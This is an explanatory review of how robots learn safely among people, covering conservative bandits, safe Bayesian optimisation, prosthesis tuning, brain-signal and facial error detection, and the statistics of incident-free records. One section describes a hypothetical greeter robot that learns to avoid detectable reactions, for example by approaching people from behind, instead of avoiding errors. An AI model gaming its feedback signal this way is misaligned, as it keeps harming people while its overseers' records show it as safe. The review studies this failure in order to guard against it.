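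Under the closure reward, slow, detailed speech and fast, detailed speech each failed in all of their first five trials. In the next 450 encounters, the program tried one four more times and the other three. An ε-greedy program with ε at 0.1 would have chosen each seven or eight times through exploration alone. If the failures had hurt people, having fewer of these trials would have been a clear benefit.

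However, the program may abandon a good action after a few unlucky trials. If s and f start at 1, a style that has failed in all nine of its trials has only a 0.6% chance of drawing a success rate above 40%, which is about the leading style's rate. The robot could therefore take hundreds of encounters to discover its mistake.

There is only weak evidence that this happened here. The researchers also ran the robot for 450 encounters in which it used all six styles about equally often. Conversations closed properly in 21 of 72 encounters with slow, detailed speech and 35 of 74 with fast, detailed speech. But the researchers warn against comparing these results with the learning results, because these data came mainly from holidays, while most of the learning took place on weekdays, and the visitors differed. The results support this warning, since eight failures in a row would have had a probability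 of about 0.6% if weekday visitors had responded to fast, detailed speech as holiday visitors did.

If the visitors really did differ, a robot that learns on weekdays can be wrong about holidays, and the more certain it is, the longer it will take to adjust. The researchers describe a remedy they did not use, multiplying the old counts by a factor slightly below 1 at each update. The robot then gradually forgets and explores again, so it also repeats some old errors.

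Learning did not visibly improve the robot's overall results either. With Thompson sampling, it succeeded in 57%, 36% and 57% of encounters under the three rewards, compared with 58%, 37% and 58% when it used the styles equally. The difference between holidays and weekdays makes this comparison unreliable too. The study shows that a robot can learn online among the public with little risk of physical harm, but the risk was low mainly because the researchers chose six mild actions. If the greeter had followed the same cold-start plan with its original twenty actions, it would have tapped five of its first hundred visitors.

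None of the three rewards specifically measured discomfort. A visitor who leaves irritated and one who gets her directions and hurries off both count as failures if neither says goodbye. The program was also a bandit that treated all encounters alike, so it could not have learned effects that depend on the situation. In a later analysis, people on their own gave lower ratings than groups, and two of the styles seemed less suited to keeping a conversation going in a crowd. The researchers tested dozens of such effects, so some may be due to chance.

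### Setting a budget for exploration

A designer who already has an acceptable action can limit how much the robot loses by trying others. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) gives the example of a company that tests alternatives to its website but is willing to lose at most 10% of its revenue. If the usual action, the baseline, earns b each time, then after every choice t the learner must satisfy

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × t × b,

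where r₁ to rₜ are the rewards so far and α is the fraction the designer is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget, which must never fall below zero.

If α = 0.1 and b = 1, each use of the baseline adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the budget, and a trial that yields no reward subtracts 0.9. Nine uses of the baseline offset one such trial, so even in the worst case one choice in ten can be exploratory. Successful trials add to the budget and allow more exploration.

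The budget starts at zero, so the robot has to begin with the baseline. Its first visitors therefore get the greeting that already works, instead of the errors a learning robot usually makes early on. A smaller α makes the robot more cautious, and with α = 0.01 it must use the baseline 99 times for each worthless trial. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that an established algorithm of this kind often repeats the baseline for a very long time before exploring, and proposes a less wasteful way of checking the budget.

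An action tried on a person can earn a negative reward. If the greeter earns 0.5 for waving and loses 1 when a tap makes someone recoil, each wave adds 0.05 to the budget and each such tap uses up 1.45. The rule then allows one tap for every 29 waves. A good learner would stop tapping long before it used up its budget, but the rule itself permits almost as many taps as the robot would make by choosing at random among twenty actions.

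The budget is also shared across everyone the robot meets. After 290 waves, the greeter could tap ten visitors in a row, and those ten gain nothing from the pleasant greetings that other people received. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that every choice must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. This forbids worthless trials, so the robot can try a new action only if it can predict the result from similar ones. The paper assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's known features. But an expected reward is an average, so the rule could still allow the joke that offends people on the phone.

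*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the budget to choices that depend on the situation, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends it to problems where actions have later consequences. All these versions need a baseline, and they protect people only to the extent that the reward reflects harm.

### Expanding from a safe setting

Some choices are settings on a scale, such as how far from a visitor the greeter stops. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts with a setting known to be acceptable and moves outwards only as evidence suggests that other settings are acceptable too. Sui and colleagues published a well-known version in 2015, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used the approach in 2016 to tune a small drone.

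The program fits a curve to the results so far, usually with a method called a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty at every point. The uncertainty is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance from them. The program may try a setting only if even a pessimistic estimate is acceptable:

predicted value − margin for uncertainty ≥ safety threshold.

Suppose the staff know that visitors are comfortable when the greeter stops 1.5 metres away, and they want comfort to stay above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The program predicts a comfort of 5.5 at 1.3 metres, give or take 1, so the pessimistic estimate is 4.5 and the robot may try it. At 1 metre the prediction is also 5.5, but give or take 2, so the pessimistic estimate is 3.5 and the robot may not try it yet. If visitors are comfortable at 1.3 metres, the uncertainty at 1 metre shrinks, and the robot may eventually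 be allowed to stop there.

The method assumes that similar settings have similar effects. But a person's comfort might drop suddenly once the robot comes within arm's reach, and the robot would learn this by making someone uncomfortable. The method also can't expand gradually from waving to tapping, because there are no actions in between.

### Asking when unsure

A robot can sometimes ask a person what to do instead of guessing. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani et al., 2024) studied this with a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. The robot had six ways of spearing a piece of food, combining three tilts of the fork with two rotations. It could also ask the person which of the six to use.

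The robot asks when its favourite option might well be the wrong one. To measure this, the program takes an optimistic estimate of the second-best option and subtracts a pessimistic estimate of the best:

G = optimistic estimate of second-best − pessimistic estimate of best.

If the best option has an estimated 70% chance of success and the second-best 60%, both give or take 20 points, then G is the second-best option's upper estimate minus the best option's lower estimate, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Once experience has reduced the uncertainty to 5 points, G = 0.65 − 0.65 = 0. The robot asks a question when G is greater than the question's predicted burden multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

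Banerjee and colleagues estimated that burden in an online study of 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Participants answered a robot's questions while doing other tasks, then rated how demanding this was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first two groups rated it slightly more demanding on average (0.40) than the third group did (0.36).

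In the main experiment, 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, used the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The robot mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and slips off the fork unless the robot tilts it. The robot's success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and people's workload rose 47% less than with one that always asked. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported little effort with any of the methods, perhaps because they often ask for assistance in daily life.

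Asking people fewer questions can make a robot less successful at feeding them. In simulation, a robot that relied on ratings from therapists and people with mobility limitations asked questions about a third of the foods, and its average success was 34%. Average success was 73% for a robot that always asked and 29% for one that never asked. These averages come from only three runs, but they suggest that success depends heavily on how much weight the robot gives to people's workload.

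The experiment covered picking up food, not bringing it to someone's mouth, so an error only damaged the food. Asking also requires a person who knows the answer. The feeding robot's user can see the food and say how to spear it, but a visitor cannot tell the greeter whether she will like a joke she hasn't heard. Asking would also interrupt her if she is on the phone.

A robot with no experience is unsure about nearly everything, so it would have to ask for help nearly all the time. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this by first training the program on 12 other foods. But prior training can also make a robot confident in a wrong action, so that it doesn't ask for help when it should.

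### Tuning a knee while someone walks on it

A person wearing a robot cannot step away from it when it makes an error. A powered artificial knee, for example, carries its user's weight, and a bad setting can make the user stumble. But the right settings depend on the user's body and way of walking, so someone has to find them by trying settings on the user.

A common kind of controller works like an adjustable spring with a brake. Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, give its turning force as

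τ = K(θₑ − θ) − Cω,

where θ is the angle of the knee and ω is how fast that angle is changing. The stiffness K pulls the knee towards a resting angle θₑ, and the damping C resists movement. These three settings take different values in each of four phases of a step, which makes twelve in total. A prosthetist can spend hours adjusting them by hand.

In 2019, Wen, Brandt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune all twelve settings of a robotic prosthetic knee while people walked on a treadmill. NC State's *Reinforcement Learning Expedites 'Tuning' of Robotic Prosthetics* explains that the knee began with randomly selected settings. The program compared the knee's movement with a normal pattern and learned which changes brought it closer. It reached the target after an average of 300 strides, or ten minutes, and did better when it started with what it had learned in an earlier session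 with the same person.

Only two people took part, one with an amputation and one without, so the study could not establish how often the method causes a fall. Huang, one of the researchers, acknowledged that control errors might cause stumbles and falls outside the laboratory, and that more tests would be needed to show that the method is safe.

Later studies tried to make tuning faster and more practical. Li, Wen and colleagues developed an algorithm that needed less data and applied its learned policies to new users and tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis* (2021), Wu, Li and colleagues had the artificial knee copy the movement of the wearer's other knee, and tested this with two people without amputations. In *Human-prosthesis cooperation* (2022), the program adjusted the settings every four strides, and participants walked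 for about two minutes at a time to avoid tiring.

The most recent of these studies, *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026), moved from the treadmill to a short walkway like those in clinics. It used a knee already on sale and left the knee's own controller in place. The learner made a change every six strides. It could change only four settings that prosthetists normally adjust, each by up to 15% of its range at a time. The researchers limited the target knee angles to values they considered safe, and participants wore an overhead harness.

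Three men without amputations walked on the knee using an adapter, and one of them did two trials with different targets. All four trials reached the target within 8 to 18 changes, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. The man who did two trials stumbled in both, after two changes in one and three in the other. He recovered quickly, and nobody fell or needed the harness to catch them.

The stumbles are what one would expect from early errors, because each trial began with random settings, and limiting the size of each change does not make those settings safe. Four trials without a fall are also weak evidence of safety. By the same calculation as for the greeter's jokes, the upper confidence limit on the fall rate is 60% of trials.

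The policy had also been trained beforehand on data from another man, who walked on a treadmill through 150 random changes and so experienced most of the exploration. The paper does not report whether he stumbled. The program was due to update its policy after every 12 changes, but three of the four trials finished before the first update. The trials show that one person's data can help tune the knee for others, but they provide little evidence about whether learning is safe while it is happening.

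### Gaits that people never want to repeat

Exoskeletons, robotic frames that people wear to help them walk, present a similar problem. The aim is comfort, but engineers have no reliable formula for it, so the program asks users which of two gaits they preferred. People often find it easier to compare gaits consistently than to score them.

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) applied preference-based learning to Atalante, an exoskeleton that walks without crutches. The program chose only among gaits that engineers had computed in advance. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the method to more features of the gait, again using a precomputed library. *POLAR* (2022) describes how researchers used human preferences to tune the walking of a powered prosthesis.

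A gait that keeps an exoskeleton upright can still frighten the person wearing it. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) therefore asked users to rate each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. A "very bad" gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the user never wanted to repeat it. The program tried to learn which gaits users would rate very bad and avoid them.

Three people without disabilities each tried 40 of 1,750 possible gaits, which differed in step length, step duration, and how far the hips rolled and tilted. The program learned from the first 30 gaits and predicted each person's ratings of the last 10. Most predictions were within one category of the person's actual rating. All three people disliked gaits with the least roll or tilt, but they disagreed about step length and duration, so one person's favourite gait might not suit another.

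To learn quickly, the program picked gaits whose ratings would be most informative. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that as the program gets closer to what a person likes, the most informative options can be ones she finds mediocre, so she sees no improvement even though the robot is learning. Their method proposes options that are easy to tell apart and that get better over time. People who used it to teach robots to hand over objects and make expressive gestures preferred it to the alternatives.

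The exoskeleton program was also less cautious about very bad gaits than safe Bayesian optimisation would have been. It was willing to try a gait if

predicted value + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad".

With a positive λ, the program tends to treat unfamiliar gaits as acceptable, while with a negative λ, it avoids them until it has evidence that they are. Li, Tucker and colleagues considered an occasional very bad gait tolerable and argued that methods designed to prevent catastrophes would be too restrictive. The first gait was random, so the program could not guard against a very bad one at the start.

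In simulation, lowering λ reduced the number of very bad gaits the program tried. With λ at −0.45, the program still predicted preferences among the remaining gaits about as well as one with no restriction. The experiment with people used a λ of +0.45.

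## Can a robot tell from a person's reaction that it has made an error?

Asking people what they want helps only if the robot knows when to ask and the people know the answer. Otherwise the robot has to judge its actions from people's reactions, and it will keep repeating an error it doesn't notice.

A person reacts only after the robot has acted, so detecting reactions can help the robot stop repeating an error but can't prevent the first one. Suppose the museum greeter chooses among its twenty actions at random and permanently drops an action the first time it detects a bad reaction. If it detects 80% of recoils, it taps 1.25 visitors on average before it stops, and if it detects only half, it taps two. It will also drop acceptable actions because of false alarms. If acceptable actions set off false alarms one time in ten, the greeter will have dropped about five of its nineteen acceptable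 actions after fifty visitors.

### Using brain signals as a reward

When people see something go wrong, their brains produce an electrical response called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography can detect this response through electrodes on the scalp. The response is involuntary, as *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out, so people don't have to interrupt what they are doing to give feedback.

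In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used this response to teach a robot arm what hand gestures meant. Eight participants gestured left, right or forward, and the arm had to learn to move the same way. After about 30 gestures, a tone cued participants to add a fourth gesture, upward. An infrared sensor recorded each gesture as four numbers, and nobody told the program what they meant.

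The program was a contextual bandit, which is a bandit that takes the situation into account. For each possible movement, it calculated

predicted reward + α × uncertainty,

and chose the movement with the highest total. The uncertainty is large for movements the program has rarely tried with similar gestures, and α sets how strongly this encourages it to try them. If the program detected an error-related potential after the movement, the reward was −0.25. Otherwise it was 1, so the program took the absence of a signal as approval.

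The researchers first had to train a decoder to recognise each person's brain response. Each participant watched the arm make 540 preprogrammed movements, 60 of them deliberately wrong. These errors were harmless, but a robot whose errors could hurt or offend people could not collect its training data this way.

### Learning with and without pretraining

In the cold-start sessions, the program started with no training on the gestures. In the warm-start sessions, the researchers had pretrained it on one to three examples with perfect feedback. Most sessions lasted 90 gestures, or about 24 minutes.

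| | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 17 | 20 |
| Wrong movements | 31.8% | 12.6% |
| Brain signals misread | 23.1% | 12.8% |
| Gestures misread | 5.7% | 5.9% |

The arm clearly learned in both conditions, since a robot choosing at random among four movements would be wrong 75% of the time. Without pretraining, it made many errors in the first third of a session and far fewer in the second, even though participants had by then added the new gesture. With pretraining, it made few errors throughout, with a slight but statistically insignificant rise after the new gesture. Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner explain in *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy* that in an earlier study, the team had always pretrained the program to avoid a run of errors at the start.

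One cold-start session shows that even a good error decoder helps little at first. The arm made 15 errors in 120 movements, and the decoder caught 14 of them. But 11 of the errors came in the first 20 movements, including all of the first four.

Some early errors are unavoidable without prior knowledge. Even if a robot learned each gesture separately, had perfect feedback and never repeated a mistake, it would make 1.5 errors per gesture on average, or six for four gestures. The cold-start robot averaged about 29 errors in 90 movements. The extra errors presumably came from imperfect feedback, misread gestures and the program's continued exploration.

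The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining. To spare participants frustration, the researchers always ran the warm-start sessions first, so people may have been more tired during the cold-start ones. Tiredness could have made their brain signals harder to read and so slowed the robot's learning.

### Missed errors and misread gestures

For one participant, cold-start learning failed because the decoder kept missing the robot's errors. The rewards, which are 1 when the decoder detects no error and −0.25 when it detects one, help to explain why. If the decoder misses half of all errors, a wrong movement receives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the program rates it as fairly successful. The right movement would receive a higher average reward, but the program can only learn this by trying it.

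Kim and colleagues suggest that repetition may also make errors harder to detect. A person who has seen the arm make the same mistake several times may come to expect it, and this could change the brain's response. They did not test this. If they are right, a robot could be least able to detect the errors it repeats most often.

Across the cold-start sessions, the number of errors the decoder missed correlated strongly with the number of wrong movements (0.93), while the number of false alarms did not correlate significantly. The 0.93 correlation overstates the effect of missed errors, because the decoder has more chances to miss an error when the robot makes more of them. The proportion of errors missed is a fairer measure, and its correlation with wrong movements was 0.71 in the cold-start sessions and not significant in the warm-start sessions.

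A misread gesture can cause the program to learn the wrong response from correct feedback. If a participant gestures left but the sensor records right, the arm moves right. The participant sees an error and the decoder detects it, so the program learns not to move right when someone gestures right. If the decoder misses the signal, the two mistakes cancel out and the program learns the correct pairing. Kim and colleagues conclude that misread gestures affect learning only indirectly, through the feedback, while misread brain signals affect it directly. Misread gestures were also less common in this experiment.

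### Why many alarms are false

A detector can be fairly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because most actions are not errors. Suppose 10% of a robot's actions are errors, and its detector catches 80% of errors but also raises an alarm after 10% of correct actions. In 100 actions, it raises eight real alarms and nine false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 47%.

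If the robot improves until only 1% of its actions are errors, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 7%, even though the detector is no worse than before. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' results, about 68% of alarms were real in the cold-start sessions, compared with 49% in the warm-start sessions, where the robot made fewer errors.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review of 13 studies, gives the decoder's accuracy in the gesture experiments as about 87%, which matches the warm-start sessions. But the robot moved correctly about 87% of the time in those sessions, so a decoder that never reported an error would have been about as accurate.

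The robot can check an alarm by repeating the suspect action in the same situation, although this means making the error twice if the action is wrong. If the detector raises a second alarm, the probability that the action is wrong rises from 47% to 88%, assuming the detector's mistakes are independent.

Noisy brain signals can still be useful. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that these signals sped up learning for a seven-jointed arm reaching past obstacles, although success depended on how much weight the program gave them. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a rehabilitation study in which a program learned to recognise intended hand movements. The program's accuracy rose from chance towards that of its error detector, which was only 68.8% for participants without spinal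 cord injuries and 64.2% for those with them.

All 13 studies in the review took place in laboratories. Kim and colleagues' participants wore 64 electrodes, which would be impractical for museum visitors.

### Reading faces, voices and posture

Cameras and microphones are more practical in public, and people often react visibly when a robot fails. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. It sometimes made deliberate errors, such as forgetting to put a cup under the machine. Forty-nine people used it, and they reacted to 42 of its 43 errors.

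That result doesn't mean a robot could have detected 42 errors, because the researchers knew when each error occurred and looked for a reaction, whereas a robot sees a reaction and has to work out whether it made an error. People also reacted to each other, their phones and their surroundings, especially in groups. They laughed during 35% of the errors, but also laughed outside errors in 33% of the interactions. The second figure covers whole interactions, which lasted about five minutes on average, so laughter was probably more concentrated around errors than the two figures suggest, but a laugh alone is still weak evidence of an error.

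Since 2024, researchers have compared automatic detectors in an annual competition called ERR@HRI. The 2025 competition used nearly 16 hours of recordings of 42 people talking to a social robot or a voice assistant. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) gave competitors baseline programs to beat, based on facial movements, head position, voice and words. They tested these programs on recordings of five people left out of the training data.

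| What the program had to detect | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The robot departing from its designed behaviour, such as by interrupting | 39.5% | 163 |
| The person trying to interrupt and correct the robot | 29.0% | 97 |

The overall scores imply that about one alarm in six was real in the first task and one in twelve in the second. Two teams beat the baselines in each task. A better program might still miss many errors, because people did not visibly react to all of them.

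The 2026 competition included a task that could in principle help prevent errors. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used webcam recordings of 29 people watching videos of robots or humans about to do something. The videos stopped before the outcome, and the viewers predicted whether it would be good or bad. If a robot could detect this expectation in a bystander's face, it could stop in time. But given one recording of a viewer who expected a good outcome and one of a viewer who expected a bad outcome, the baseline program would correctly tell which was which only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels also recorded the viewers' predictions, which may have been wrong.

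In the other main task, programs had to tell from 45 people's faces whether each person was watching a video of a failure or an uneventful one. The baseline's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of video, was 50.4%, again barely better than guessing. Three teams beat a baseline in at least one task, but the paper doesn't give their scores.

### When people notice but don't show it

Poor results could mean that the programs are bad at reading faces or that people's faces show little. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with an animated face. The researchers had the robot make mistakes, such as interrupting, giving too little information or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say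 whether the robot had made a mistake.

Programs that analysed people's faces did barely better than chance at finding the exchanges marked as mistakes, though they did recognise confusion in short online videos with exaggerated expressions. Other people who watched the conversations found only about half of the mistakes. Participants had often noticed a mistake without showing it.

Politeness may be part of the reason, since people often let small mistakes pass when talking to each other. The button may also have reduced visible reactions by giving participants another way to object. Either way, a better camera can't detect a reaction people don't show. People may react more visibly when a robot fails to deliver a coffee they are waiting for than when it says something slightly irrelevant. If so, the socially awkward errors a greeter is likely to make are among the harder ones to detect.

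### Differences between people and delays

Detectors work better when they have been trained on the reactions of the person they are monitoring. Liu (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, trained models on individual participants' reactions and reached an average accuracy of 93.5% across 26 people. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used a camera worn around the neck to record facial movements from below the chin. Their detector outperformed standard methods based on video of the face and generalised particularly well to new data from the same person.

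A detector trained on one person might suit a therapy robot that sees the same child every week, but the museum greeter would have to make errors with each new visitor to learn how that visitor reacts.

Reactions can also grow stronger as errors accumulate. Liu cites work in which people were confused by a robot's first failures and became visibly frustrated after several. A detector that recognises only frustration would miss the early errors, when prompt correction would help people most.

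Detection also takes time. Kim and colleagues' decoder used brain activity from up to 0.7 seconds after the arm began to move. In that time, a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 70 centimetres. Detection this fast might let a robot interrupt a long movement, but not a tap on the shoulder. Programs that analyse faces and voices often need longer. To prevent long delays, Cao and colleagues limited competitors to 12 seconds of behaviour at a time in one task and five in the other. A recording that long may also cover several of the robot's actions, so the program may link the person's reaction to the wrong one.

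### Learning to avoid the reaction instead of the error

If a robot's reward depends on the reactions it detects, it can increase its reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that draw no reaction it can detect. Suppose the greeter's camera can't see the faces of visitors who have their backs to it. The greeter would then detect fewer recoils when it tapped people from behind than from the front, and it might learn to approach them from behind. Its recorded error rate would fall, but visitors would be just as startled.

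Kim and colleagues' reward rule would make this worse in a museum, because a movement that the person doesn't see earns the full reward of 1. In their experiment, participants watched the arm and reported rarely missing a movement, and the arm could not distract them. A mobile robot has more ways to avoid being seen.

A designer can reduce this risk by treating an absent or unreadable reaction as missing data instead of approval. The robot could also ask people directly. Janssens and colleagues recommend designing conversations to elicit feedback where the robot needs it. If the robot asked after every alarm from the detector in the earlier example, it would ask 17 questions per 100 actions, nine of them unnecessary, and would never ask about the two errors the detector missed. So it should also ask after some randomly chosen actions that set off no alarm.

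## How strong is the evidence that learning was safe, and what do the rules require?

If a robot doesn't detect people's discomfort, its records will make its learning look safer than it was. To show that learning was safe, researchers have to count errors independently of the robot and publish the count.

### What a study would have to report

The basic record is a list of every error the robot carried out, with its severity and the number of the interaction in which it happened. Without the severity, a badly timed joke counts the same as a blow to the hand. Actions that a supervisor cancels in time belong in a separate list of interventions, which shows what the robot would have done without help. If the number of interventions falls, the robot may have improved, or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention.

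Near misses matter because there may be no collisions in a small study. One measure of how close a near miss came is the inverse of the time to collision. If a robot is 1 metre from a person and approaching at 0.5 m/s, they will collide in 2 seconds, so the score is 0.5 per second. At 0.25 metres and the same speed, the score is 2 per second.

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this measure in a virtual reality experiment. Forty-four people sorted crates that a virtual robot delivered and took away. The robot was not learning. Participants gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down to rate whether it kept enough distance. One group could do this at any time, while the other answered a prompt after every third crate.

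People who were prompted gave more ratings than those who volunteered them, 9.2 per person compared with 5.2, and more of their ratings were positive, 93% compared with 78%. But the volunteered ratings were a better guide to how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as people finished a task, when the robot's worst moments might already have passed, so a study that asks people only at fixed times may miss incidents. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who gave no ratings, who may have been content or too busy to complain.

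People who drop out can distort the results in a similar way. Suppose 50 people start a study and ten leave after the robot upsets them. If the remaining 40 rate their comfort at 6 out of 7, and the ten would have rated it at 2, the published average is 6, but the average for all 50 would have been 5.2.

A study also needs a comparison with a fixed policy, because people recoil from robots that aren't learning too. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* compares its learned policy with an earlier hand-built one. The learned policy succeeded in 96.0% of interactions and the hand-built one in 85.7%, and people rated their overall quality about the same. But the learned policy had been trained in a simulator before these interactions, so the comparison does not show how much harm or discomfort it would have caused by learning with people.

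Such comparisons also need many people. A study needs about 435 independent interactions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% at the usual significance threshold.

### What studies do report

Few studies come close to this. In the studies of social robots that Akalin and Loutfi surveyed in 2021, the most common measure was the total reward the robot collected. Several studies reported only how the program's estimates developed, and a few had no evaluation. Reward can rise even if the robot makes many errors early on. Akalin and Loutfi write that safety constraints seem to get little attention because most interactions take place in laboratories, where researchers can step in.

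More recent work has similar gaps. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from human feedback. Only four focused on robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions. One measured perceived safety and one measured trust. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 people, and the participants in the larger studies did not represent the robots' intended users.

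Much of the other evidence involves no people. Gu and colleagues found that most of the safe-learning methods they reviewed did not consider human-robot interaction. *HRIBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that work with people, comes with a warning not to treat it as a real-world safety evaluation. For tasks involving physical contact, Zhang and colleagues report that data on failures and near misses are scarce and that no common benchmark tests different safety methods on the same task.

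Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, finds that most results come from a single user or a small group, and suspects that researchers choose the group size for convenience. Yu proposes that every paper report the number of interactions, the minutes of human time and the number of different participants. Papers now often count a simulated attempt and a patient's judgement as one sample each, although only the judgement takes up a person's time. The three numbers would measure how much contact people had with the robot, but would not record what went wrong.

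The table compares the reporting in some of the main studies in which robots learned or adapted around real people.

| Study | Learner | Protection | People | Errors during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues, handshakes | Deep Q-network, from scratch | Four mild actions | Members of the public | Recorded but not published |
| Senft and colleagues, classroom | Nearest-neighbour program | Vetting by a teacher | 25 children | Only the teacher's decisions counted |
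| Peng and colleagues, mobile robots | Program that learns from takeovers | Takeover | A supervisor and people nearby | Collisions and near misses not reported |
| Hirose and colleagues, SELFI | Learned addition to a base policy's score | Base policy and remote operators | Passers-by in one building | Interventions counted, collisions counted only afterwards |
| Han and colleagues, DR-MPC | Learned blend with a path follower | Check for unfamiliar situations | Up to four at a time | Near-collisions counted in periodic tests |
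| *What you reward is what you learn*, shopping mall | Thompson sampling | Six approved ways of speaking | Over 1,400 encounters | Unsuccessful conversations counted, discomfort not measured |
| Kim and colleagues, gestures | Contextual bandit | Harmless movements, some pretraining | 8 | Every wrong movement counted |
| Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, knee | Pretrained tuning policy | Limits on each change, harness | 3 | Stumbles reported, with their timing |

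Only the last two studies show reasonably well when the robot's errors happened, and they had eleven participants in total. The mall study had by far the most encounters, but it recorded whether conversations went well, which is a poor measure of harm.

### What a record without incidents can prove

Suppose a study does count incidents and finds none. If each interaction independently has a probability p of an incident, the chance of none in n interactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

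(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Unless n is small, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the incident rate. The formula for the greeter's jokes gives about 3.7/n, because it sets the chance of a clean record at 2.5% instead of 5%.

With 25 children, the limit is 3/25, or 12%. With 1,400 encounters, it is about 0.2%. Even 0.2% may be too high for serious harm, since it would allow two incidents a day in a museum with 1,000 daily visitors. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the robot would need 30,000 encounters without an incident.

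The classroom and mall studies did not establish these limits, because the rule of three requires a count of zero incidents and neither study counted incidents of harm. Researchers who do count may still miss some. If observers notice only half of the incidents, a count of zero gives an upper limit of 6/n, or 24% for 25 children.

The limit also applies to the average over all n interactions, but a learning robot's errors tend to come early. If a robot causes no incidents in 1,400 encounters, the limit for its first 30 encounters alone is still 10%. To show that the cold start was safe, researchers would have to repeat it with new people, resetting the robot's learning each time.

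Repeated interactions with one person are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a robot's sudden movements always frighten one child in ten and never bother the others. If the robot interacts 1,000 times with one child and never frightens her, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the chance that an interaction frightens a child. But there was a 90% chance of picking a child who doesn't mind sudden movements, so the 1,000 interactions provide about as much evidence as one.

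Usually people's reactions vary somewhat from one interaction to the next, and the truth lies in between. A common correction divides the number of interactions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of interactions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's reactions. The classroom robot carried out about 1,200 actions with 25 children, or 48 each. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 5.7, and the 1,200 actions would count as about 210 independent ones. A clean record would then give a limit of about 1.4% per action instead of 0.25%.

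The knee study illustrates the same problem. Both trials with stumbles involved the same man, so the stumbles affected one person in three. Coroiu and colleagues dealt with this in their virtual reality experiment by analysing participant data separately from data on individual ratings.

Interactions with different people can also be correlated, because a mistake in the policy can affect everyone the robot meets before the next update. Even a long record without incidents under one policy is therefore weak evidence that the next policy is safe.

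### Who took part, and who was watching

Having a researcher in the room changes what a study measures. If the researcher reassures a nervous child or moves a chair out of the robot's way, the results show how safe the robot and the researcher were together. Participants may also hide their irritation out of politeness, or stay calm because they trust the university not to let the robot hurt them, and neither reason applies to a shopper who meets the same robot alone.

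Participants are also rarely typical users. Coroiu and colleagues recruited people from their own research institute. Han and colleagues' participants already knew the robot, and the men who tested the knee had no amputations. People who volunteer for a robot study are probably less afraid of robots than average, and the people an error would hurt most, such as frail patients, are often absent. A low error rate with robotics students may therefore be a poor predictor of the error rate in a care home.

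Novelty makes it harder to interpret changes over time. People may forgive a new robot because it is interesting, or find it alarming because it is unfamiliar, and both effects are likely to be strongest when the robot is making most of its errors. People also get used to robots. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, participants' answers suggested that they became more comfortable over repeated trials, although neither interaction length nor success rate changed significantly.

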